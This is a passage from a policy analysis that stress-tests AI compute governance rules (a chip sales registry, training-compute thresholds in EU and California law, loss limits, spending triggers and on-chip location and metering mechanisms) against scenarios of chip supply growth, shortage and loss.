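The controls cut Chinese companies off from imported high-bandwidth memory, but SMIC still makes AI chips for Huawei, though far fewer than TSMC makes for Nvidia. Chinese models spread abroad because anyone can download them. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on one from Alibaba. The main attempt to make other countries dependent was the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the US government announced that it would rescind the framework.

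Cheap Chinese models have not stopped OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from growing, so the investment has held up better than Rhodium Group feared. But developers elsewhere can learn from American methods. Demand for power has risen as expected, although chips currently limit the industry more than power does.

Some of these assumptions are hard to score because they combine two claims. For instance, controls could slow Chinese chip production without widening the American lead. Rhodium Group lists developments to watch, including delayed Chinese product launches and Chinese investment in foreign data centers, but for most of them it doesn't give a level at which the policy should change. The American lead in hardware also depends on Taiwan's factories continuing to run, which is not among the five assumptions.

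### Scenarios severe enough to break the rule

Bank regulators have long experience with stress tests that were too easy. A bank stress test calculates whether a bank would have enough capital left after a shock such as a deep recession. *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision*, which the Basel Committee of international bank supervisors issued in 2009, found that banks' tests before the financial crisis had not projected large losses relative to either their capital or their later losses.

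The registry would pass a similarly mild test. If shipments doubled every year instead of growing 2.5-fold, sales from 2027 to 2029 would total 14 times the 2026 level. Chips sold before 2027 amount to 1.67 times that level, so the registry would cover 14 / 15.67, or 89%, of the computing power in use.

A reverse stress test starts from failure and looks for the scenarios that would cause it. The Basel Committee's *Stress testing principles* include it among the methods for banks. Let N be total shipments from 2027 to 2029, with 2026 shipments equal to 1 and no chips retiring. The registry meets its purpose if

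N / (N + 1.67) ≥ 0.7

which requires N to be at least 3.9. It therefore fails if shipments grow less than about 14% a year. Even if they stayed at the 2026 level, N would be 3 and the registry would cover only 64%. No factory has to stop for this rule to fail.

One line of algebra is enough when only shipments are uncertain. When several quantities are uncertain, an analyst can use robust decision making. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed this method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) for what they call deep uncertainty, where people don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value them. A computer runs each candidate policy through hundreds to millions of scenarios, and the analyst looks for one that performs reasonably well across most of them rather than one that is best in a single forecast.

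An algorithm then searches the results for combinations of conditions in which the policy does badly. *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support* (Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker, 2016) describes two measures for judging such a combination. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall within the combination, and density is the share of cases within it that are failures. For the registry, a few thousand runs with different shipments, resale rates and retirements might show that low shipments explain most failures.

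Robust decision making suits a rule that an analyst can model, especially when the people involved dispute the probabilities. But it reveals weaknesses without showing how to fix them, and the analyst has to make many choices with little guidance. It also can't reveal a cause of failure that the model leaves out.

### Four pass marks

A compute rule should meet four standards in each scenario. The levels here are for the registry:

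| Pass mark | Level |
|---|---|
| The rule catches what it is meant to catch | The registry covers at least 70% of AI computing power at the end of 2029 |
| It does not catch many others | At most 10% of reports concern chips that nobody uses for AI |
| It can be administered | A staff of 30 can check each year's reports within the year |
| It does not worsen the disruption | No delivery waits more than a week for paperwork |

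Broadening a rule so that it misses fewer of its targets often makes it cover more things it wasn't meant to. If the registry included every graphics card, it would miss fewer AI chips but include many gaming computers. For a rule about AI models, the regulator would count models instead of chips.

The scenario can also affect the regulator's workload and budget. In a shortage, staff receive more reports because more chips change hands, while a slump may reduce the regulator's funding.

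The last pass mark is easy to overlook because most rules do little harm in normal times. But if sellers needed approval for each shipment, slow approvals could lengthen a shortage. A rule that allocated scarce chips according to what each company already held would give companies a reason to hoard chips before a shortage.

Regulators should publish the levels before anyone runs the test. The registry's worst result across the four scenarios is 42%. A regulator who had already seen that number could set the standard at 40% and announce that the rule had passed.

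### A weighted average or a minimum

Suppose the regulator is also considering a second design, in which data-center owners report every chip they hold, whatever its age. Some owners would not comply, so assume the design covers 75% of computing power in every scenario. The probabilities below are invented. They add up to 100% because each scenario stands for all the futures that resemble it.

| Scenario | Probability | Sellers report | Owners report |
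|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 40% | 94% | 75% |
| Long shortage | 45% | 81% | 75% |
| Investment fall | 10% | 51% | 75% |
| Sudden loss | 5% | 42% | 75% |
| **Weighted average** | | **81%** | **75%** |
| **Lowest result** | | **42%** | **75%** |

A regulator should make sellers report if it goes by average coverage, but owners if it requires 70% coverage in every scenario. The average would favor owners only if the investment fall and the sudden loss had a combined probability above about 31%, with the investment fall still twice as likely as the sudden loss. Even if 10% of chips failed and were retired each year, the sellers' version would cover 57% in the investment fall and 49% in the sudden loss, still below 70%.

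An average makes sense when good results can make up for bad ones and the probabilities are reasonably well known. It works for administrative costs, because savings in most years can pay for an expensive one. A minimum standard suits coverage better, because 94% coverage in a boom would not help a regulator find chips in a crisis. It also avoids an argument about probabilities that nobody can settle.

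The method's weakness is that its results depend on which scenarios are included. Anyone who dislikes a rule can add a scenario extreme enough to make it fail, so each scenario needs a plausible cause.

We can also compare each design with the best alternative in the same scenario, as Lempert and colleagues do. The largest shortfall is 33 percentage points for the sellers' version, in the sudden loss, and 19 for the owners' version, under steady growth. This comparison favors the owners' version and needs no probabilities, but it too depends on which scenarios are included.

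For the registry, it makes sense to first reject any design that misses the minimum, then use the average to choose among the rest.

### Amending the rule and testing it again

The regulator could also fix the sellers' version by adding a one-time inventory of chips sold before 2027. If the inventory found 60% of them, the registry would cover 97% under steady growth, 92% in the long shortage, 80% in the investment fall and 77% in the sudden loss. In every scenario, it would meet the minimum and cover more than the owners' version. For the registry to cover 70% in the sudden loss, the inventory would have to find about 48% of the older chips.

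The amended rule still needs a test of the other vulnerable assumption, that buyers keep their chips. Suppose buyers have resold a fifth of the registered computing power without telling anyone. Under steady growth, this lowers coverage from 97% to 78%. The sudden loss without any resale gives 77%. The rule passes in both cases, but it fails when the resale and the sudden loss are combined, because coverage drops to 61%.

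Testing one failure at a time would have missed this. The two failures are also likely to occur together, because a shortage makes used chips more valuable. *Annex 2D Principles on Stress Testing* (2018), from Malta's financial regulator (MFSA), notes that banks made the same mistake before the financial crisis, when their tests gave too little consideration to events happening together and to feedback effects.

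Requiring buyers to report resales would help. Dewar and colleagues would call this a shaping action, because it makes the assumption less likely to fail. The inventory is a hedging action, which prepares for the assumption failing. A regulator can often take both, but should test each amendment against all four pass marks. For example, an inventory would require forms from thousands of owners, and a staff of 30 might not be able to check them in a year.

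### Choosing signposts

The regulator might prefer not to pay for an inventory unless shipments fall. It then needs to know when to decide, which is the main question adaptive policy pathways are designed to answer. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) developed this method for problems such as water management in the Netherlands. They first define success, which in their Dutch example means no floods for 100 years and water shortages no more than about once a decade. A policy reaches a tipping point when it no longer meets that definition, and the date depends on the scenario. They estimated that the existing Dutch plan would last about 30 years and that improvements could add about ten.

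The method suits gradual changes that leave time to prepare the next measure. It is less useful if most of the world's chip output stops suddenly.

The regulator finds the deadline for a decision by working backward from the date the registry must be ready. If an inventory takes six months to authorize and a year to carry out, the decision has to come by the end of June 2028 for the registry to be ready at the end of 2029. Estimates of chip shipments appear roughly a quarter late, so a signpost that depends on shipments after the first quarter of 2028 will come too late to inform the decision.

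Each signpost needs a level, a date and an action that someone has agreed to take:

| Public data | Level | When to check | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital-spending guidance from Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta | Combined plans for 2027 are below 2026's $730 billion | February 2027, then after each quarter's results | Draft the inventory order |
| Contract prices for ordinary memory | 30% below the September 2026 level for three months | Monthly until June 2028 | Ask memory makers whether orders fell or supply grew |
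| Orders for chipmaking tools | Below the year-earlier level for two quarters in a row | Quarterly until June 2028 | Lower the shipment forecasts for 2028 and 2029 and repeat the test |
| AI chip shipments | The 2027 total is below 1.3 times the 2026 total | March 2028 | Order the inventory |

The shipment level comes from the reverse stress test, since 3.9 over three years is 1.3 a year. The other levels are starting points, and a regulator should check how often each would have given a false alarm. Early signs are less certain, so they trigger only actions that take little effort and that the regulator can easily reverse.

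*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) recommends signposts that can be measured, give enough warning and rarely mislead. The signposts should also be credible to the people who must act and fit how their institutions make decisions. For example, an agency that sets its budget every October may be unable to act on a warning that arrives in November.

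No single series meets all these criteria. Shipments matter most to the registry, but outsiders can only estimate them, and late. Spending guidance comes out promptly but can mislead, as when Microsoft cut its plans because suppliers were behind schedule. One series can also catch a problem that another misses. If shipments were 1.4 in 2027, then 0.5 and 0.75, the registry would fail without triggering the shipment signpost, but spending guidance or tool orders might give warning in time.

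*How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2019) advises using as few signposts as will cover every critical uncertainty, because overlapping ones give a false sense of confirmation. The cloud companies' spending plans and Nvidia's sales forecasts largely reflect the same money, so a rise in both is little more evidence than a rise in one. Other series make sense only together. For example, a fall in memory prices probably means that new factories have eased the shortage if chip shipments are rising, but that demand has weakened if shipments are falling too.

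None of these series would give warning of an earthquake. Dewar and colleagues argue for hedging immediately when an assumption could fail by surprise. If Taiwan's output stopped in January 2027, the regulator would still have nearly 18 months to order the inventory. But it would be asking owners to reveal chips that had just become scarce and valuable, and some would hide them. An inventory in 2027, before any such shortage, would probably find more of the older chips, so there is good reason not to wait for the signposts.

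## Testing training-compute thresholds

As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more models, including many that are no longer remarkable. Better algorithms cause the opposite problem by letting developers build equally capable models without reaching the threshold. Both problems had begun by late 2026, while chip supply was still growing fast.

### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. It can argue that its model is less capable than expected for that much compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that is as capable as those above it. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the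 Council objects within a few months.

California's main AI safety law, SB 53, sets its training-compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. A developer that trains a model above the threshold must publish a report on each new model. If the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

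Only California's Legislature can change these numbers. A California State Assembly analysis explains that an earlier draft of the law let the attorney general adjust the definition, but the final version only has the Department of Technology offer guidance. The department must make recommendations every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check.

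New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Congress has not passed a comparable law, but the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If Congress adopted a definition, California's department would have to align its recommendations with that definition as far as the state law's purposes allow.

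A newer California bill, SB 27, applies to developers that have both trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, which introduced it through a state senator on December 8, 2026.

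### A first filter and its errors

Heim and Koessler defend a training-compute threshold as a first filter. Developers can calculate a run's compute before it starts, so a regulator can identify which models to examine before anyone uses them. Large runs are also expensive, so most small companies would fall below the threshold. Regulators would then use capability tests and other evidence to decide which duties a model needs.

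Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) objects that the link between compute and risk is too weak and changes too quickly. Small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier, thanks to better data and methods. Developers can also improve a model with little extra training compute, such as by letting it reason longer before it answers. Hooker recommends thresholds that move as models change, combined with other measures of risk.

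Heim and Koessler accept much of this, so the dispute is mostly about which errors are tolerable in a filter. If the threshold catches a harmless model, later tests can clear it after some paperwork, but nobody tests a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Hooker's objection is therefore much more serious for a threshold that is too high than for one that is too low.

### Two forecasts of model counts

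Two forecasts from 2025 estimate how many models will exceed these thresholds. Both use Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes models that were state of the art, widely used, highly cited, expensive to train or historically important.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, first forecast the total compute used for AI and then divide it among models. They assume that the total grows 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates: 6.3-fold, from the training compute of models released between 2017 and 2023, and 3.4-fold, from a separate forecast that gets three times the weight. They allocate 40% of the compute to models for public release until 2026 and 30% afterward.

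Kumar and Manning divide that compute by model size using the pattern in 296 models from 2017 to 2023. Models ten times as large together received about ten times as much compute. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (90% interval, median 165) and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ (90% interval, median 81).

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects that the largest training run will grow 4.6-fold a year, based on projected spending on chips, performance per dollar and training time. It then estimates the compute of each year's other models from the historical distribution of models' compute relative to the largest run. It projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030.

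Epoch AI also considered two extreme scenarios. If investment levels off and only three models a year use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, 61 models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. If investment booms and more than 50 models a year use that much, the total is 528.

Both growth assumptions are well above the recent 2.5-fold yearly growth in computing power sold, so they can hold only if developers devote a growing share of the world's chips to AI training. Developers have been doing that, but the share cannot grow forever.

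Epoch AI's tally, the closest thing to a public count, stops in mid-2025. By then it had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ and 22 more that it could not rule out. It put only two above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and, as a speculative estimate, Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Reaching 30 by the start of 2027 would take 28 more models in a year and a half. That looks doubtful now that Anthropic has disclosed how little compute most of its 2026 models used.

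The count is uncertain. Epoch AI rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. It inferred many of the others from benchmark scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 for models whose compute was known. The method also tends to overestimate the compute of newer models, since better algorithms give them higher scores for the same compute.

### Model counts if growth slows

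A simple formula shows how much the counts depend on growth. If models ten times as large get ten times as much compute in total, every tenfold range of model size contains about the same number of models. Kumar and Manning's median is 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. Taking 15:

new models above the threshold per year ≈ 15 × log₁₀(M / T)

M is the year's largest training run and T is the threshold. If M starts with Grok-3 in 2025 and grows 4.1-fold a year, the formula gives 95 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, reasonably close to Kumar and Manning's median of 81. If M grows 2.5-fold a year, the formula gives 76.

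For the four scenarios, suppose the largest run in 2026 is 10²⁷ FLOP and then grows in proportion to the installed stock of chips.

| Scenario | Largest run in 2029 | New models above 10²⁶, 2027–29 | New models above 10²⁵, 2027–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 81 | 126 |
| Long shortage | 5.3 × 10²⁷ | 68 | 113 |
| Investment fall | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 54 | 99 |
| Sudden loss | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 50 | 95 |

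Under steady growth, the number of new models above 10²⁶ rises from 15 in 2026 to 33 in 2029. By then, the law would cover models with less than a hundredth of the largest run's compute. A regulator whose staff could handle 15 models a year would need to double in size or examine each model less carefully.

The number of models that cross the 10²⁶ threshold depends less on the rate of growth than on the number of developers. Even in the sudden-loss scenario, about 15 models a year cross it until 2029, as in 2026, because developers still have their old chips. But if only three models a year came within a factor of ten of the largest run, as in Epoch AI's low scenario, 10 models would cross the threshold in three years after a sudden loss, instead of 50.

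These are counts of notable models, so the number regulated would differ. For example, Kumar and Manning point out that the EU would not regulate models available only in China but might regulate companies that modify someone else's model.

### Capability below the threshold

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. With the two earlier estimates of algorithmic progress, sixfold and threefold a year, the compute needed falls as follows:

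| Time | Compute needed at sixfold progress | Compute needed at threefold progress |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| After three years | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

A capability that takes 32,000 H100s to train in 90 days would take about 150 H100s for the same period after three years of sixfold annual progress, or about 1,200 after three years of threefold annual progress.

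In the sudden-loss scenario, three years would bring only about 1.8 years' worth of algorithmic progress under Greenblatt's model. The compute needed would then fall to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the sixfold rate and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the threefold rate. The lowest figures in the table are probably too low, because many algorithmic improvements save less compute in smaller runs, as Davidson explains.

Even with these corrections, a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss such models in every scenario. A regulator might not notice, because in the sudden-loss scenario the number of reports would stay at about 15 a year while more and more capable models appeared below the threshold.

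Lowering California's threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would offset 1.3 years of algorithmic progress at the sixfold rate and 2.1 years at the threefold rate. California would therefore have to lower its threshold repeatedly, and the EU's lower threshold would need the same repeated reductions a year or two later.

### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, were already below 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN cites, so it is not low simply because it omits a later stage of training.

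A Claude model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a "frontier model" under California's definition, so that law would not require Anthropic to publish a report when releasing it. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. The law would then require its plan for managing catastrophic risks to cover that model, but not models below the threshold.

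Anthropic's compute total for a model may differ from the legal one, because when a developer builds a new model by modifying an earlier one, California counts the compute used for both. A model just under 10²⁶ by Anthropic's count could therefore exceed the legal threshold, but the many models that used considerably less compute would probably still fall below it.

It is less clear whether the strongest Claude models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, who raised this doubt in reply to backslashN, guesses that Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that methods developed since could match it with 10²⁶. If he is right, the threshold still covered the most capable models in 2026, but equally capable models could soon be trained without exceeding it.

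The disclosure also leaves out unreleased models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model Anthropic had released. Anthropic has not disclosed how much compute it used to train any of the three, although California's law can apply to a model before its release.

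The disclosure is less serious for the EU. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fall outside California's definition but would be at three times the EU's threshold. If Anthropic published the total training compute for each model, outsiders could count how many fall between the two thresholds and how many fall below both.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a regulator wants its compute rule to meet two requirements in 2029. The rule should still cover any model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2026, and it should cover at most 30 new models a year, the most the regulator's staff can examine. The table uses the earlier formula to compare four ways of setting the threshold. For effective compute, the calculation uses a threefold annual improvement in algorithms in every scenario.

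| Line in 2029 | Steady growth | Long shortage | Investment fall | Sudden loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP | 33 | 26 | 20 | 19 |
| Raised 2.5-fold a year | 15 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| One-tenth of the largest run | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute | 54 | 47 | 41 | 40 |

**A schedule** works only if the forecast behind it is right. A government that expected steady growth might raise the threshold 2.5-fold a year to keep the number of models it examines at 15. In the sudden-loss scenario, it would then have about one model to examine in 2029. A schedule that lowered the threshold would avoid that, but the government would have to guess the rate of algorithmic progress years in advance.

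**A threshold tied to the largest training run** keeps the workload steady. Kumar and Manning's 90% interval is 6 to 35 covered models a year. However, the threshold rises with the largest run even if models below it are dangerous. In 2029, under steady growth and threefold algorithmic progress, an exempt model could have 420 times as much effective compute as a model just below 10²⁶ in 2026. In the sudden-loss scenario, it could have 46 times as much.

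Regulators would also have to know the size of the largest training run, and Anthropic's disclosure shows that outside estimates can be very inaccurate. One developer could exempt its rivals by training a model with more than ten times their compute. This is most likely in a shortage, when a few companies may hold most of the chips. Developers would struggle to know before training whether the law would apply to them.

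**Effective compute** meets the capability mark by design. If algorithms have become 27 times as efficient since 2026, a run of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP counts as 10²⁶. But the rule would cover at least 40 new models in every scenario, well over the limit. The true number is probably higher, because databases of notable models miss many of the smaller ones. The regulator would also need to agree with developers on the efficiency gain. After three years, threefold and sixfold progress a year imply thresholds that differ by a factor of eight, and the best evidence is in the developers' private experiments.

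None of the four thresholds meets both criteria in any scenario. Under these assumptions, no other compute threshold would either, because better algorithms let more developers reach the 2026 frontier each year. The regulator has to hire more staff or use other evidence to decide which models deserve a full examination.

### Measuring the model instead

A **capability test** measures the model abilities that concern the regulator, regardless of how many chips the developer had. A law could apply its strictest duties to any model that exceeds a set score on tests in areas such as hacking or biological weapons knowledge. Chip supply would then affect how many models need testing but not the score that triggers the duties.

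Tests come after the developer has trained the model, though, and a weak test may miss what the model can do. Someone also has to decide which models to test, and a low compute threshold is an easy way to do that. Kaplan proposes testing a finished model's capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring, and also measuring AI's role in developing new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

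**Pretraining loss** can be measured earlier. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, another way of expressing loss. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone.

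Loss falls when developers improve their algorithms as well as when they use more compute. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone. Setting a loss limit also requires no chip forecast, since developers would take longer to reach the limit in a shortage.

The timing would have been hard to predict, however. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzed 13 models that OpenAI had tested on its own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, OpenAI makes a year's worth of its earlier progress in about seven weeks. A regulator who had used the old trend to schedule changes to a loss limit would have been far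 behind by the summer.

A loss limit does not capture improvements made after pretraining, and those from reinforcement learning can be large. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining could lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

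Developers could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model could be extremely capable but never use the letter "Z", and so predict ordinary text worse than its abilities warrant. They still think a loss limit would do some good as part of a wider set of limits. To serve as a legal trigger, the limit would need a common test text that developers could not prepare for and a separate check on later training.

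### Regulating the developer

A trigger based on spending or size applies to the company, so the duties it imposes can cover every model the company trains, however little compute each one uses. Auditors already check revenue, and a company usually knows before it starts a training run whether it exceeds the threshold. A size trigger therefore does well on the criteria that California's department must consider.

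Leading developers would probably stay covered by SB 27 in all four scenarios. You reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. If about 60% of that goes to research and training, as in 2025, Anthropic could cut its research spending by 90% and still be over SB 27's $1 billion line. It would also still meet the compute condition, because one past model above 10²⁵ FLOP is enough.

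The spending rule's weakness is that it misses small developers. For example, Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025, well below a rate of $1 billion a year even if staff costs doubled the total. As algorithms improved, smaller companies would find it easier to catch up with the 2026 frontier. At $2 per chip-hour, 150 H100s for 90 days cost about $650,000, though a company would also have to pay for experiments or learn the methods from others. Both a spending rule and California's revenue threshold would miss that company in every scenario.

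Chip prices also affect which companies reach a spending threshold. In a shortage, a company might pass $1 billion because chips had become more expensive, even though it could train no more than before. If investment fell and chips became cheap, a company could train much more without reaching the threshold. The law could adjust for this by counting the computing power a developer uses, but outsiders would find that harder to check than its spending.

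The most robust combination covers large developers by size, uses a low compute threshold to find everyone else, and uses capability tests to decide which models face the strictest duties. The regulator would have to lower the compute threshold as algorithms improved. It could review the threshold whenever new models below it matched the test scores of models above it, without waiting for a scheduled date.

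In its first review, California could require companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report on every model above 10²⁵ FLOP. The law would then again cover any 2026 Claude model between the two thresholds, and few new companies would have to comply. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) go further, with basic safety standards that all AI companies would have to follow. A mistake in the compute threshold would then matter less, because a model below it would still have to meet those standards.

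## Testing chip controls and caps on compute

Training-compute thresholds apply to a model regardless of which chips its developer used. An on-chip mechanism works only on chips that have it, so its reach depends on how many new chips factories ship. The effects of export controls and caps also depend on supply. A limit on the speed of exported chips does little to restrict a buyer if better chips stop appearing, and a cap that allows 20% of a developer's compute for research becomes much tighter when the developer's total compute stops growing.

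### What a chip could check

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use, and location checks are among the closest. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that fast can't be in mainland China, unless someone has copied its key. A slower reply proves little, since ordinary network delays could explain it. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

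Meters that count a chip's operations are much further off. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and an owner could probably tamper with them. A more secure design spreads thousands of small blocks across the chip. Each block has an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the block halts the chip when the allowance reaches zero unless a regulator has issued a new license. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, but nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, then another 4 years for enough chips to have the feature.

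### How quickly a mechanism spreads

If every chip shipped after a certain date has a mechanism, the share of the world's AI computing power that it covers is

coverage = new shipments / (new shipments + older chips)

For a January 2027 start, the calculation is the same as for the hypothetical sales registry, which also excluded chips sold before 2027. If 2026 shipments equal 1, coverage at the end of 2029 ranges from 94% (24.4 / 26.0) under steady growth to 42% (1.2 / 2.87) in the sudden-loss scenario.

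No chip maker could ship a secure meter by January 2027. If development began then and took 18 months, the first chips with meters would ship in July 2028.

| Every new chip has the mechanism from | Steady growth | Long shortage | Investment fall | Sudden loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 94% | 81% | 51% | 42% |
| January 2028 | 84% | 64% | 37% | 38% |
| July 2028 | 72% | 51% | 29% | 37% |
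| January 2031 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row assumes four years of development. In the July 2028 row, coverage is higher in the sudden loss scenario than in the investment fall scenario because nearly all shipments in the sudden loss scenario come in 2029, after the mechanism is ready.

The four-year estimate for deployment also assumes fast growth. If each year the stock of chips grows by a factor g and a share s of the old chips survives, coverage after n years is 1 − (s/g)ⁿ. With 2.5-fold growth and no retirements, coverage reaches 97% after four years. If the stock stays level and owners replace 10% of their chips a year, it reaches only 34%.

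High percentage coverage can still leave a lot of computing power uncovered. With a July 2028 start, chips without the mechanism would amount to about 220 million H100-equivalents under steady growth and 55 million in the sudden-loss scenario. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 320,000 H100s for 90 days, so anyone who wanted to hide one would have plenty of unmonitored chips in either case.

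### The Chip Security Act

In November 2026, Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, a location requirement for exported chips, as part of the annual defense bill. The version a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on chips sent abroad. If Congress passed that version in December, the January 2028 row would roughly show its coverage of chips outside the United States, assuming foreign stocks grow at the same rate as the world total.

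Chip makers have said different things in public and in private about whether they can meet the bill's chip-tracking requirements. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him the company could carry them out. Nvidia, a member of the association, put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is plausible because the H100 already has the secure hardware that a location check needs.

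The bill calls only for techniques feasible on the day it becomes law, so it would not lead to meters. It also lets the department choose audits instead of location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a smuggler could prepare for the bill's "periodic" audits and says inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice.

The requirement also covers chips that change hands within a foreign country. This would help in a shortage, because a used chip could come under the law when its owner resold it, provided the owner reported the sale.

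### Reaching the chips already in use

If the mechanism started in January 2028, it would have to reach about half of the older chips to cover 70% of computing power in the investment-fall or sudden-loss scenario. In the long-shortage scenario, it would have to reach 17% of them.

A firmware update is the quickest way to add checks to AI chips. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecast of when hardware checks could be ready, predicts that updates will make location checks and licensing possible within months, and notes that Nvidia already seems to offer optional location verification. Updates give weak protection against an owner who has physical access to the chip and wants to defeat the check.

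Retrofitting, which adds a sealed device to existing servers, gives stronger protection, especially if inspectors check for tampering. The forecast puts wide deployment at 2029 to 2033 at the earliest, or 2030 to 2034 if chip makers wait for governments to draft the rules. Work on the leading design has stalled for lack of money, so few retrofits are likely to be in place by the end of 2029.

Replacing the chips in major data centers would take perhaps three to five years, according to the same forecast, but this also depends on supply. Under steady growth, factories would ship enough computing power in 2027 alone to replace everything in use at the end of 2026. They would need until late 2029 in the investment fall scenario and until mid-2030 in the sudden loss scenario. No government is likely to order owners to scrap working chips when they can't buy new ones.

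A register of older chips records who should have them, and Ansari considers it feasible in the near term. Inspectors can check whether chips of any age are still there and what they are being used for, which a register cannot show. They need to see only a random sample. If a data center has registered 100,000 chips and secretly sold 1,000, an inspector who asks to see 300 at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one that is gone (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

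For the next three years, a regulator would do best to combine firmware location checks with a register and random inspections, since none of these needs new chips. Work on meters should start anyway, because under steady growth each year of delay multiplies the number of chips without meters by 2.5.

### American export rules in December 2026

Until January 2026, American officials presumed they would refuse licenses to export advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processor and more memory, qualifies. Faster chips still face a presumption of denial.

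Exporters also have to meet conditions on supply and use:

- American customers must not wait longer for their orders because of the export.
- Making the chips must not take factory capacity from equally or more advanced chips for American users.
- Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

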